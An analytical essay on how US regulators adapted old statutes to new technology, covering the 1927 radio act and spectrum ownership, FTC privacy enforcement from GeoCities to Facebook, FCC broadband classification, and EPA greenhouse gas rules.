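The *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, broadcast at 990 kilohertz. In September another Chicago station moved to within 40 kilohertz of it, and the *Tribune* sued in state court. In *Tribune v. Oak Leaves*, Judge Francis Wilson issued an injunction in October and upheld it on 17 November. No precedent covered radio, so he drew on trade-name law, which gives a business rights in a name under which it has built up goodwill, and on water rights. He concluded that "priority of time creates a superiority in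 right" and ordered the other station to stay at least 50 kilohertz away. This was a temporary order from one trial court, but other stations soon filed similar claims. The ruling suggested that judges could settle disputes over frequencies without a new statute, by treating the first user of a frequency as something like its owner.

By then both houses of Congress had passed radio bills. The House passed Wallace White's in March 1926, before the Zenith ruling, and the Senate passed Clarence Dill's on 2 July. Both would have licensed stations in the public interest. White's bill, which drew on the fourth radio conference, left control with the Commerce Department, while Dill's created an independent commission. In December, President Coolidge told Congress that he did not want another independent agency and preferred a board that would meet only when needed.

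The compromise, which Coolidge signed on 23 February 1927, set up a Federal Radio Commission of five members, one from each of five geographic zones. The commission was supposed to run licensing for one year. After that, most of its powers would pass to the Secretary of Commerce, and it would handle disputes and appeals. Congress kept extending the year until 1934, so the Commerce Department never got its licensing power back, as Dill had expected. The department kept its radio research, and the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *August 1912* notes that it still has an office of spectrum management.

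### What the commission inherited

The new commission began by ordering stations back to the frequencies that Hoover's department had given them. It kept the broadcast band at 550 to 1,500 kilohertz, citing the inconvenience to listeners whose sets could not receive anything else. It required 50 kilohertz between stations in the same city, the distance Wilson had chosen in Chicago. In July 1927 it declined to renew 83 licences. The commission stated in its third annual report that, between stations with otherwise equal claims, "the station which has the longest record of continuous service has the superior right", although it denied that this amounted to a property right.

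Southern members of Congress complained that their region had too few stations, and in 1928 Congress passed the Davis Amendment, which required the commission to divide licences equitably among the five zones. In response, the commission issued General Order 40 that August, sorting the channels into three classes. On a clear channel, one powerful station had the frequency to itself at night and could reach listeners hundreds of miles away. Regional channels carried several medium-sized stations far enough apart to avoid interference, and local channels carried many weak ones. Each zone received eight clear channels.

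Most stations changed frequency that November, so the incumbents kept their rank more than their exact frequencies. Large commercial stations did well. Most educational stations got part-time assignments, and the number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933.

The Communications Act of 1934 kept the main radio provisions of 1927 almost unchanged but replaced the commission with a permanent, seven-member Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC also took over the regulation of interstate telephone and telegraph service, and much later it had to decide how the act applied to broadband. The table compares the rules of the Commerce Department years with those that followed.

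| Feature | Commerce Department years | From 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast band | About 550 to 1,500 kHz after Hoover's changes | Same |
| Established stations | First come, first served, with the best channels for large stations | Preference for the longest continuous service |
| Licence | Free, revocable, ninety days in practice | Free, revocable, up to three years |
| Sale of a station | Wavelength normally went with the equipment | Same, with the regulator's written consent |
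| Foreigners | Citizens and US companies only | Also no alien directors, and at most a fifth of voting stock in foreign hands |
| War | President could close or take over stations | Same |
| Test for a licence | None | "Public interest, convenience, or necessity" |
| Who decided | The Secretary | A commission, with appeal to the courts |
| Election candidates | No rule | Equal opportunities on any station that admitted one |

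The band and the ranking of stations clearly carried over, because listeners owned sets built for the band and station owners had paid for their places on it. The licence changed more than its form suggests, since anyone could demand one under the 1912 act, but after 1927 an applicant had to persuade the government to grant it.

Whether Hoover's department caused the overall design is less clear. Britain also began with a telegraph-era law, which gave the Post Office control of wireless licences. In 1922 the Post Office used it to license a single broadcasting company, the forerunner of the BBC. An old licensing law could therefore lead to a monopoly or to hundreds of private stations. Hoover's choice to keep licensing private stations probably mattered more than the statute he used. By 1927, closing those stations would have been costly and unpopular.

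### Where the "public interest" test came from

Congress took the phrase from public utility law, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry on the subject. American states commonly required a railway or power company to obtain a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" before building a new line, and Congress had applied the same test to interstate railways in 1920. The test was usually meant to prevent wasteful duplication, so it tended to protect existing companies.

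In November 1925 the National Association of Broadcasters proposed that the basis for licences "should be convenience and necessity, combined with fitness and ability to serve", with due consideration for existing stations. Hoover had long argued that applicants should have to show something beyond commercial selfishness. The phrase "convenience and necessity" was new to radio law in 1927, but the industry had already been using it at Hoover's conferences.

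A utility usually accepts price controls and a duty to serve every customer in return for protection from competitors. Broadcasters got a barrier to entry without most of those obligations. The 1934 act stated that a broadcaster was not a common carrier, meaning a business legally required to serve all comers. Congress did impose some duties, such as equal treatment of political candidates, and left the commission to work out what else the public interest required.

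### Should somebody have owned the airwaves?

The 1927 act allowed "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", and every applicant had to waive any claim to a frequency based on past use. The 1934 act kept the waiver, which is now in section 304 of the communications title of the US Code, according to Justia's table of repealed sections. For decades afterwards, the government gave licences away. When several applicants wanted the same one, the commission held a comparative hearing to decide who would serve the public best. The winner could later sell the station, and with it the value of the frequency. Hazlett cites an estimate that the free television licences of 1975 were worth nearly $860 million a year to their holders, in 1985 dollars.

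The economist Ronald Coase came across a 1951 article in which Leo Herzel, a Chicago law student, proposed that the FCC lease channels to the highest bidder (Medema, 2021). Coase developed the idea in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). Licensing was usually defended on the grounds that private broadcasting had produced chaos before 1927. Coase replied that land would be chaotic too if one person could plant a crop on it, another could build a house over the crop and a third could knock down the house to park cars. Once someone owns the resource and can charge for it, he wrote, "Chaos disappears; and so does the government", apart from a legal system to define rights and settle disputes (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2023). Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists* recounts that when he presented the proposal to the FCC, the first question was whether it was "all a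 big joke".

Coase thought Congress saw that somebody had to stop stations from interfering with one another and wrongly inferred that the government had to choose the stations. Hazlett accepts Coase's economics but not his history. On his account, everyone in Washington understood property in frequencies by 1926, because stations were openly buying and selling them and a judge had just begun to protect them. He argues that Congress refused to recognise ownership because licensing suited the people making the decision. The large stations got free frequencies and protection from new competitors, and politicians got influence over a powerful medium. Hazlett also thinks Hoover let the chaos continue on purpose, because Hoover declined to appeal the Zenith ruling and called no conference in 1926, although broadcasters and newspapers were asking him to arrange something.

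Moss and Fein agree with Hazlett that Congress knew what it was rejecting, but they give a different reason for its decision. Lawmakers feared that a few companies would buy up the stations and control political debate. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said in 1926 that anyone could start a rival to a newspaper trust, but the number of stations was "necessarily limited", so the public would be helpless against a radio trust. Moss and Fein compare frequencies to votes, since a market in votes would move them to the people who wanted them most, yet almost nobody thinks that justifies allowing one.

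The documents count against Coase's history, because they clearly show that lawmakers had thought about private ownership. In January 1926 Senator Robert Howell proposed making licence holders disclaim any vested right, and he explained that he wanted to force such claims into the open while the industry was young. A narrower version of Coase's claim may still be right, since the debates quoted by Hazlett and by Moss and Fein were about stations acquiring rights by use and selling them to each other, and nobody in them proposed that the government hold an auction.

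Hazlett's chronology also conflicts with Kahn's account, which shows that House and Senate negotiators proposed the waiver of ownership in early July 1926, when they failed to agree on a full bill. The resolution missed the president's signature because the session was ending, and it became law on 8 December. Hazlett presents it as an instant reaction to the Oak Leaves decision in November, but it was proposed months before that decision and days before Donovan's opinion. Moss and Fein note that the economist Charlotte Twight raised a similar objection to the timing. The case may still have added urgency. White later said that he had long expected the courts to recognise priority of use, and Congress was acting on that expectation before any court had done so.

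The evidence that Hoover engineered the chaos is thin. He said he would welcome a test case, and the confusion plainly helped his bill. But in July the government's lawyers told him he could not control wavelengths, hours or power, so he had only persuasion left.

Moss and Fein have the better explanation of the statute. Monopoly was a concern throughout the hearings from 1924 onward, and the 1927 act barred licences for companies that courts had found guilty of monopolising radio. Their point about foreign owners is weaker than they suggest. They argue that profit-seeking broadcasters would not have wanted a rule that reduced the number of possible buyers, but the 1912 act had already limited licences to citizens and American companies, and Congress was tightening that restriction in 1927.

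They also concede that lawmakers never explained why antitrust law would not have been enough. Congress could have recognised private rights in frequencies and limited how many one company could hold. It did not seriously pursue this, which suggests that members valued control for other reasons as well. Dill wanted the government to keep "complete and absolute control" over who could broadcast, which goes some way beyond preventing a monopoly.

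The commission's later actions fit Hazlett's account much better. A regulator worried about too few voices would have looked for more channels, and extending the band to 2,000 kilohertz would have increased their number by about half. The 1925 conference of broadcasters had voted against this, and the commission also rejected it in April 1927. Listeners would have needed new sets to hear the additional stations, but those who kept their old sets would have lost nothing. Fear of concentrated power therefore seems to explain well why Congress refused to allow ownership, while the interests of established stations seem to explain well how the commission used its authority.

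The ban on ownership was more a reaction against the Commerce Department than a holdover from it. The department had tolerated sales, which showed senators what a market in frequencies looked like. James Couzens of Michigan objected at the 1926 hearings that Congress should not be "creating a franchise value for the privilege to broadcast". The act created that value anyway, because it kept licences scarce and free of charge but still allowed stations to change hands with the regulator's consent.

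In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1998), Hazlett asks why auctions took so long to arrive. The FCC replaced comparative hearings with lotteries for some licences in 1981, but Congress did not authorise auctions until 1993, and even then it excluded radio and television stations. Licensing without auctions lasted at least partly because broadcasters and members of Congress continued to benefit from it, so lock-in is not needed to explain its survival. Moss and Fein point out that no other country chose a market in broadcast frequencies in the 1920s either, so the American decision was either less clearly a mistake than Coase implied or a very common one.

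## Internet privacy: the Federal Trade Commission without a privacy statute

Congress replaced the 1912 radio law within a year of its failure in court, but no similar court defeat has prompted it to pass a general privacy law. It has passed privacy laws only for particular kinds of records, such as those of banks, hospitals and video shops. Since 1998 the main federal check on what companies do with personal data has been the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that predates the electronic computer. Courts have narrowed the FTC's powers but have never barred it from acting on privacy.

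### Deceptive and unfair

Congress set up the FTC in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition". In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that this phrase required harm to competitors, so the FTC could not stop a company from cheating its customers unless it also harmed competitors. In 1938 Congress removed this limit by adding "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to section 5 of the FTC's statute.

A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that affects the consumer's decision. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Deception is usually easier to prove because the FTC doesn't have to show an injury or weigh it against benefits. The FTC has since brought AI cases on the same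 two grounds.

Neither the deception test nor the unfairness test mentions privacy. In the 1990s, companies began posting privacy policies on their websites, partly to persuade lawmakers that they could regulate themselves. If a company promised not to sell customers' names and then sold them, its policy was a false statement to consumers, which section 5 already covered. In effect, the FTC enforced rules that companies wrote for themselves. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) points out a drawback of this approach: most companies had no duty to promise anything, so a company without a policy had no promise to break.

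The FTC could not easily fill this gap with a general rule. Its rulemaking power, which dates from 1975, required public hearings and cross-examination. Congress added more steps in 1980 after a bitter fight with the agency, and Szoka (2014) notes that the FTC then stopped using the power. That left the agency with lawsuits. Customers could also sue, but few did. Several sued after airlines gave passenger records to the government following the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they lost, mainly because they could not show that a broken privacy promise had cost them anything.

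### GeoCities, from complaint to order

GeoCities hosted personal home pages for more than two million members and was by some reports the third most visited website from American homes. Its application form required some personal details and asked for others as optional, such as income, education and marital status. In August 1998 the FTC announced a settlement with GeoCities in the agency's first internet privacy case.

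The complaint against GeoCities had three counts, all for deception. GeoCities had told members it would use their details only to send the offers they had asked for, but it sold or rented those details to marketers. It had said it would not release the optional details without permission, but did so anyway. It had also given the impression that it ran a children's club and some contests, when volunteers ran them and kept the children's information.

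The order did more than bar GeoCities from misleading its users. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (1998), the company had to post a notice explaining what information it collected, why, who would receive it, and how people could see their data and have it removed. It needed a parent's express consent before collecting details from children aged twelve and under. It had to delete existing adult members' information on request, and children's information unless a parent agreed to let the company keep it. GeoCities also had to ask the marketers to delete the data they had bought, and stop dealing with any that refused. The order ran for twenty years. It imposed no fine, but each later violation could cost up to $11,000.

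Section 5 gives people no right to see or delete their data. The FTC got these terms because a company accused of deception agreed to them, and officials justified them as "fencing-in", meaning extra duties to prevent a repeat. Commissioner Orson Swindle voted for the final order but said in a statement the FTC published that he would not necessarily support imposing the same terms on other websites through legislation or regulation.

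### The request of 2000 and the retreat of 2001

The FTC told Congress in 1999 that a law on online privacy was "not appropriate at this time". In May 2000 it voted three to two to recommend one. Its survey that year had found that 88 per cent of a random sample of websites posted at least one privacy disclosure, but only about a fifth of those that collected personal data at least partly followed all four principles it checked for (notice, choice, access and security). The Commission asked Congress to set basic standards for commercial websites and to give an agency ordinary rulemaking power to work out the details.

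Congress didn't act, and the request had lapsed by the following year. Timothy Muris, President George W. Bush's FTC chairman, said in October 2001 that it was too soon to write a workable law. He pointed out that hardly anyone could follow the notices banks had just mailed to customers under a 1999 financial privacy act. Instead, he promised to increase the agency's privacy enforcement resources by half. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an online privacy bill in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it.

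### Settlements that lawyers read as precedent

By 2014 the FTC had filed just over 170 privacy complaints, an average of about ten a year. The annual number rose from nine in 2002 to 24 in 2012. Its privacy division had about 45 staff. Solove and Hartzog analysed 154 of the complaints and found that all but six had settled. Only one case in the set had produced a judicial opinion.

"The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy," by Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, argues that the agency's privacy settlements worked like common law, the rules judges build up case by case. These settlements, called consent orders, are legally closer to contracts. But the FTC published each order with its complaint, and its staff cited earlier orders in internal memos when proposing new cases. One leading privacy lawyer said he read every order as soon as it came out. A former FTC official said the cases were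 "designed to send a message" to similar companies, because the agency could pursue only a small fraction of violations. Standards that began vague grew more specific, as they do in common law.

Companies had good reasons to settle. A first violation of section 5 usually carried no fine, so winning in court would have saved them little. They could also settle without admitting wrongdoing, although 86 of the 154 orders had terms lasting twenty years, often including outside reviews of the company's practices. The largest reported fine for breaking an earlier order was Google's $22.5 million in 2012, equal to about five hours of its 2011 revenue of $37.9 billion.

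The description seems right about how lawyers behaved, but the comparison with common law is weaker. David Vladeck, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in an interview for the paper that staff would not bring a close case. Judges develop common law largely through close cases, in which both sides have a plausible argument and a third party decides. The FTC's orders were consistent partly because the agency chose easy targets and nobody contested the result. Critics such as the law professor Michael Scott complained that the data-security cases gave companies little idea of what they had to do.

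### Three rulings

Two companies did contest the FTC's complaints, and both cases were still pending when Solove and Hartzog wrote. Hackers had broken into the systems of Wyndham, a hotel group, three times and stolen the card details of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the ban on unfair practices did not cover poor data security, and that Congress would not have passed specific data-protection laws if the FTC already had the power to regulate data security. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected both arguments. It also rejected Wyndham's claim that it had received no fair warning, but agreed that consent orders did little to show what section 5 required. The judges gave more weight to the complaints, which showed companies what sort of conduct the commissioners thought unlawful.

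An employee of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a reasonable data-security programme, in much the same words it had used in settlements for years. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed that LabMD's conduct had been unfair but threw out the order, because it banned no particular act and a court could not tell whether the company was obeying it. Many companies had accepted similar wording without a judge ruling on it, because companies that settle give up the right to appeal. The FTC then rewrote its standard order in more specific terms. I think this case is the best evidence against treating the settlements as law, because the court rejected their standard wording the first time it was seriously tested.

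The third ruling, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), concerned a payday lender and hurt the agency most. Since the 1980s the FTC had gone straight to court for permanent injunctions and, in the same cases, asked judges to make companies repay their customers. The statute mentions only the injunctions, but for decades the FTC could say that courts had "uniformly accepted" its reading. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading and overturned an award of about $1.3 billion. The agency can still recover money through slower procedures, or where a company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

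### Facebook's second order

Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011, and the agency later concluded that the company had violated the settlement order by misleading users about their control over their data, including what their friends' apps could collect. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue and more than 200 times Google's fine.

The new twenty-year order regulated how the company made decisions. Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and appoint compliance officers whom the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could not remove. Zuckerberg and the officers each had to certify compliance every quarter and faced personal penalties for certifying falsely. Staff had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. Facebook also had to check on app developers, get consent for new uses of facial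 recognition, and stop targeting advertisements with phone numbers that people had supplied for security.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, objecting that it left the company's business model unchanged and did not hold Zuckerberg personally liable, as the essay *The FTC can rise to the privacy challenge* recounts. The commission would struggle to address the first objection under section 5, which has no rule about how much data a company may collect. The 2011 terms had also proved easy to satisfy on paper. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains that an audit measures a company against fixed criteria, whereas the orders required only an "assessment" against a standard the company had set for itself.

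### What carried over

The central idea of American privacy law is notice and choice. A company tells people what it does with their data, and they can refuse some of it, usually by opting out. A federal advisory committee had set out similar principles in 1973, before the FTC made notice and choice enforceable. Lawmakers then copied the FTC's approach, and the banks' notices came from a federal law built on the same model.

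California closed the gap that Solove and Hartzog describe. A state law passed in 2003 required commercial websites that collected Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy. National companies could hardly avoid having Californian visitors, so almost every large website then had promises that the FTC could enforce. Many states also have their own versions of section 5, and some tell their courts to follow the FTC's interpretations. By June 2026, 22 states had general privacy laws. Most of these laws let people opt out of the sale of their data and of targeted advertising, and leave enforcement to officials.

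A second lasting effect was on company habits. The privacy programmes that the FTC ordered at Google and Facebook, with a responsible manager, staff training and risk reviews, became a model for firms that had never faced a complaint. How these habits affected customers is harder to know. Tim Wu, a law professor who worked on privacy legislation in the Biden White House, called notice and consent "broken" in a conversation published in *The Problem with the "Big" in Big Tech* (Hendrix and Rand, 2023). Wu thinks a dog-walking app should collect only the data that dog-walking requires, whatever its policy discloses.

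### Did the FTC's work keep a statute away?

There is a decent case that FTC oversight helped delay a privacy statute. Companies posted privacy policies partly to head off a law, and the FTC used the threat of one to push them to improve those policies. Solove and Hartzog judge that the industry's strategy succeeded "to a significant extent". Hoover had similarly complained that Congress would not replace a radio system that seemed to be working.

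The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) shows that an agency can enforce an old law and get a new one within months. In June 1998 the FTC asked Congress to require parental consent before websites collected personal information from children under 13, as InternetNews' *GeoCities Settles with FTC on Kids' Data Complaint* reported at the time. The FTC announced the GeoCities order in August, and Congress passed COPPA in October. The order and the act set the same age limit and require similar notice and a parent's consent in advance. The FTC's later rule accepted consent by mailed or faxed form or by credit card, as the GeoCities order had. The terms shared by the order and the act are weaker evidence that the order shaped the act, because industry guidelines already called for parental consent and the same officials were working on both.

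COPPA is a slightly weak counterexample, since one unfinished case could not have relieved much of the pressure for a statute. Unlike the FTC's 2000 request for legislation, it had the commissioners' agreement, and few companies wanted to be seen opposing it.

The rival account is that privacy bills fail over whether they should override state law and whether individuals should be able to sue. It fits the recent failures very well, because opponents did not need to argue that the FTC was already handling privacy. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. California, which by then had an agency to enforce its own privacy law, objected that the bill would override that law. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker and a Californian, never brought it to a floor vote. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee responsible,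 thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. Wu blames "turf" battles among Democrats, though he was on the losing side. In 2024 Cantwell and the House committee's Republican chair agreed on another bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, which let individuals sue. House Republican leaders opposed it, and the committee cancelled its vote minutes before the meeting.

The two accounts probably apply to different periods. Preemption is a hard question because it would override laws that states passed while Congress did not act. COPPA overrode inconsistent state laws and allowed no private lawsuits, but neither provision delayed its passage in 1998. If the FTC's early work contributed to the delay after 2000, it helped create the obstacle that stopped the later bills, a form of path dependence that came mostly from the state laws. However, the change of administration and the attacks of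 September 2001 would be enough to explain much of that delay.

### Europe's earlier start

European governments had begun with dedicated laws. Sweden passed a national data protection act in 1973 and France in 1978, each with its own regulator. The European Union's 1995 directive required every member state to have an independent authority and required companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for any use of personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, kept the directive's principles and the national authorities and added fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

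The directive also restricted transfers of data to countries without adequate protection, including the United States. In 2000 the two sides agreed on Safe Harbor, which let American companies receive the data if they promised to follow certain principles. The agreement needed an American enforcer, and the FTC suited the role because it could already treat false promises as deception. Europe's dedicated privacy law therefore strengthened the FTC, until the EU's highest court struck down the agreement in 2015.

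Europe's first framework for privacy regulation lasted, as America's did, which suggests that early frameworks tend to persist whether or not they come from an existing agency. The comparison also suggests that the American path began before the FTC became involved. In 1974 Senator Sam Ervin proposed a federal privacy commission, but Congress reduced it to a temporary study group and passed a Privacy Act covering the government's own records. When the internet arrived, the United States had no privacy regulator to oversee it.

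European law has not always produced larger penalties than the FTC has. The largest fine in the first five years of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation was €1.2 billion, against Facebook's parent company, about a quarter of what the FTC had collected from the same company.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

The main general privacy bill is the SECURE Data Act, which Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced in April 2026. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) showed it still in committee at the end of August. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and individuals could not sue. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* describes it as applying the core elements of the states' privacy laws nationwide. The bill would therefore write into federal law a model that developed around the FTC's enforcement and that states later adopted.

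The bill's main limit on collection keeps much of the old model. Companies could collect only what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary", wording close to Europe's, but necessity would depend on the purposes they have disclosed to users. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told a House hearing in June that a business could therefore carry on as before if it put its plans in a privacy policy that few people read. Representative Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, admitted at the same hearing that he clicks "yes" automatically, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

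The bill would also displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers push national data privacy rules amid state preemption concerns* quotes a critic who calls the bill a substantial retreat from the bipartisan bills of 2022 and 2024. Joyce has said he wanted a text that the committee's Republicans could agree on. That makes the bill easier to get out of committee but harder to pass in the Senate.

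Legislation on children's privacy is further along. The Senate approved an update to COPPA, and in June the House passed a wider package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). The privacy bills differ on when a company counts as knowing that a user is a child. COPPA requires "actual knowledge", which lets a general website avoid the law by not asking. The Senate bill would also count knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances, while the House's separate privacy bill would keep the old test for smaller companies and also cover larger ones that wilfully ignore signs that a user is a child, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The same article reported that House negotiators had agreed to let states exceed the federal standard.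 The COPPA update had not become law by August, although the FTC had tightened its own children's rules, according to Clym's *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026). The FTC could do so because the 1998 act gave it ordinary rulemaking power over children's privacy, which it sought for everyone else's privacy in 2000 but did not get.

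## Broadband and greenhouse gases: rules that changed with each administration

The FTC held roughly the same view of its privacy powers under presidents of both parties, but two other agencies reversed their positions on their own powers. The FCC ruled four times on what kind of service broadband is, and each ruling after the first reversed the one before. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger the public, regulated them for sixteen years, and concluded in 2026 that it had never had the power to do so. Congress did not change the key words of either agency's governing statute in the meantime.

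### From "basic" and "enhanced" to the 1996 act

The Communications Act of 1934 treats telephone companies as common carriers, but not broadcasters. In the 1960s companies began selling computing over telephone lines, and the FCC had to decide whether a computer service was also a telephone service. It took up the question in three long proceedings, the Computer Inquiries, starting in 1966.

The second inquiry, which ended in 1980, drew a lasting distinction between basic and enhanced services. A basic service only moves a customer's information from one place to another, while an enhanced service adds computing, for instance by changing the information or letting the customer search a database. The FCC regulated only basic services, but a telephone company that sold enhanced services had to offer the underlying transmission to its competitors on the same terms it gave itself.

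Officials drew this line because Congress would not. In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, the law professors Freeman and Spence (2014) cite a history according to which Congress spent about fifty years turning down the FCC's requests to modernise the act and left the agency to "stagger blindly".

When Congress finally legislated, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, it kept the FCC's distinction between basic and enhanced service but renamed both. Basic service became "telecommunications service", the sale to the public of transmission that does not change the information's form or content. Enhanced service became "information service", the offering of a capability for acquiring, storing, processing or retrieving information. The wording also drew on the 1982 antitrust decree that broke up AT&T.

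Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) states that the 1996 act did not address the emerging internet, which is nearly right. The act mentions the internet, mainly in provisions about indecent material, but Congress did not plainly say which category a company selling internet access belonged to. Congress also left out the FCC's requirement that telephone companies share their lines, which remained an agency rule. The FCC declined to apply that rule to cable companies in 2002 and dropped it for telephone broadband in 2005. The statute therefore kept the category but not the rule that had made it matter less. Under that rule, competitors could still buy the transmission when the finished service was unregulated.

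### Four rulings on the same words

A broadband provider carries information, usually translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use, and may store copies of popular pages nearby. If these extra functions are part of what the customer buys, broadband looks like an information service. If they only help the provider run its network, an exception in the statute covers them and broadband looks like telecommunications. Justice Antonin Scalia took the second view in 2005, comparing the provider to a pizzeria, which can hardly deny that it offers delivery just because it also supplies the pizza.

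The classification determines whether the FCC can treat providers as common carriers. From the mid-2000s, the main dispute was over net neutrality, the principle that providers should not block or slow lawful traffic, or charge websites for priority.

| FCC ruling | Category | Party in control | Court decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable) | Information | Republican | Supreme Court upheld it, 2005 |
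| 2015 | Telecommunications | Democratic | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2016 |
| 2017 | Information | Republican | D.C. Circuit upheld most of it, 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications | Democratic | Sixth Circuit struck it down, January 2025 |

Two Supreme Court decisions made the later reversals easy. *Chevron* (1984) told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that cable broadband included a telecommunications service, but *Brand X* (2005) held that the FCC could depart from such a ruling unless the earlier court had found the statute unambiguous. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many cases about federal agencies, then upheld opposite readings of the same words three years apart, without having to decide which was better.

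The FCC's decision to classify broadband as an information service also limited how it could regulate broadband later. In 2010 it adopted net neutrality rules without changing that classification. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit struck down the main rules because they imposed common-carrier duties on companies the agency had not classified as common carriers. Freeman and Spence use the case as an example of an agency straining to fit an old statute to new technology. Rather than drop the rules, the FCC reclassified broadband as a common-carrier service in 2015. It said it would not apply 27 provisions of the common-carrier law or more than 700 related regulations, and that it did not intend to set prices.

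On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit ended the cycle, at least for now. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, so the judges interpreted the 1996 definitions themselves instead of deferring to the FCC. They held that broadband is an information service because providers offer the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere, and added that they could now end the FCC's "vacillations". Advocates of the 2024 rules chose not to take the case to the Supreme Court. A future commission could try again and hope for a different appeals court, but showing that its reading was reasonable would no longer be enough to win.

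Meanwhile, states had been filling the gap, as they did with privacy. The D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality laws in 2019, and California's 2018 law survived the industry's challenge in a federal appeals court.

### A reluctant regulator of greenhouse gases

EPA, unlike the FCC, had to be pushed into its new role. Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires it to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the Administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). Campaigners petitioned EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases under this section. The George W. Bush administration refused in 2003, saying among other things that EPA lacked the power.

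In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. EPA could still decline to regulate them, but only for reasons connected to the statutory test, such as finding that the gases were harmless or that the science was too uncertain to judge.

EPA responded in December 2009 with the endangerment finding, which covered six gases, including carbon dioxide and methane. American vehicles emitted about 4.3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. EPA accepted that it would usually want a larger share before saying that a source "contributed" to pollution, but argued that a global problem with many small sources justified a lower threshold. Once the agency makes such a finding, it must regulate (Congressional Research Service, *Clean Air Act*). Standards for cars began with the 2012 model year.

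Regulating greenhouse gases also had an unintended effect, because EPA read another part of the act as requiring permits for any large source of a regulated pollutant. Congress had defined "large" as 100 or 250 tons a year, which is a lot of soot but very little carbon dioxide. EPA estimated that construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and that some six million sites would need operating permits. It therefore raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to between 75,000 and 100,000 tons in its "Tailoring Rule" of 2010. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot rewrite numbers in a statute, though it let EPA apply greenhouse gas limits to plants that already needed permits for other pollutants.

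### Do agencies hold back?

Freeman and Spence argue that this sort of conduct is typical. When Congress is too polarised to update a law that only partly fits a new problem, agencies act strategically. They do not "go for broke", because the White House, congressional committees and judges can all punish overreach, and they sometimes shrink their own jurisdiction on purpose. Freeman and Spence think agencies are better than courts at updating laws, because agencies know more and answer to elected officials. Michael Herz, reviewing the article in the online law journal Jotwell, calls this a theory of the second-best and reads Freeman and Spence as approving of bold updating when Congress is stuck.

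The claim of restraint seems right for the Tailoring Rule and for the FCC in 2015, but restraint did not protect EPA. The FCC could set aside provisions of the common-carrier law because Congress had expressly given it that power in 1996. EPA had no similar power over its thresholds, so the more moderate it tried to be, the further it moved from the statute's text. It is also hard to tell how general the pattern is, since Freeman and Spence chose the two fields they knew best, environmental and energy law.

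They also predicted that an agency policy that survives in court could last, because Congress is unlikely to override it and companies will have begun to adapt. The endangerment finding is a good test of this prediction. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2012, and it lasted sixteen years in all, a fairly long time for a regulation, before a new administration ended it in 2026. Gridlock keeps Congress from overriding an agency's new reading of the law, but also from protecting that reading against the agency's next head.

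### Power plants and the major questions doctrine

The rules for existing power plants did not last as long as those for cars. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan of 2015 used a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act that tells EPA to identify the "best system of emission reduction". EPA decided that the best system included shifting generation from coal to gas and renewables, and projected that coal's share of generation would fall from 38 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent in 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, before it took effect.

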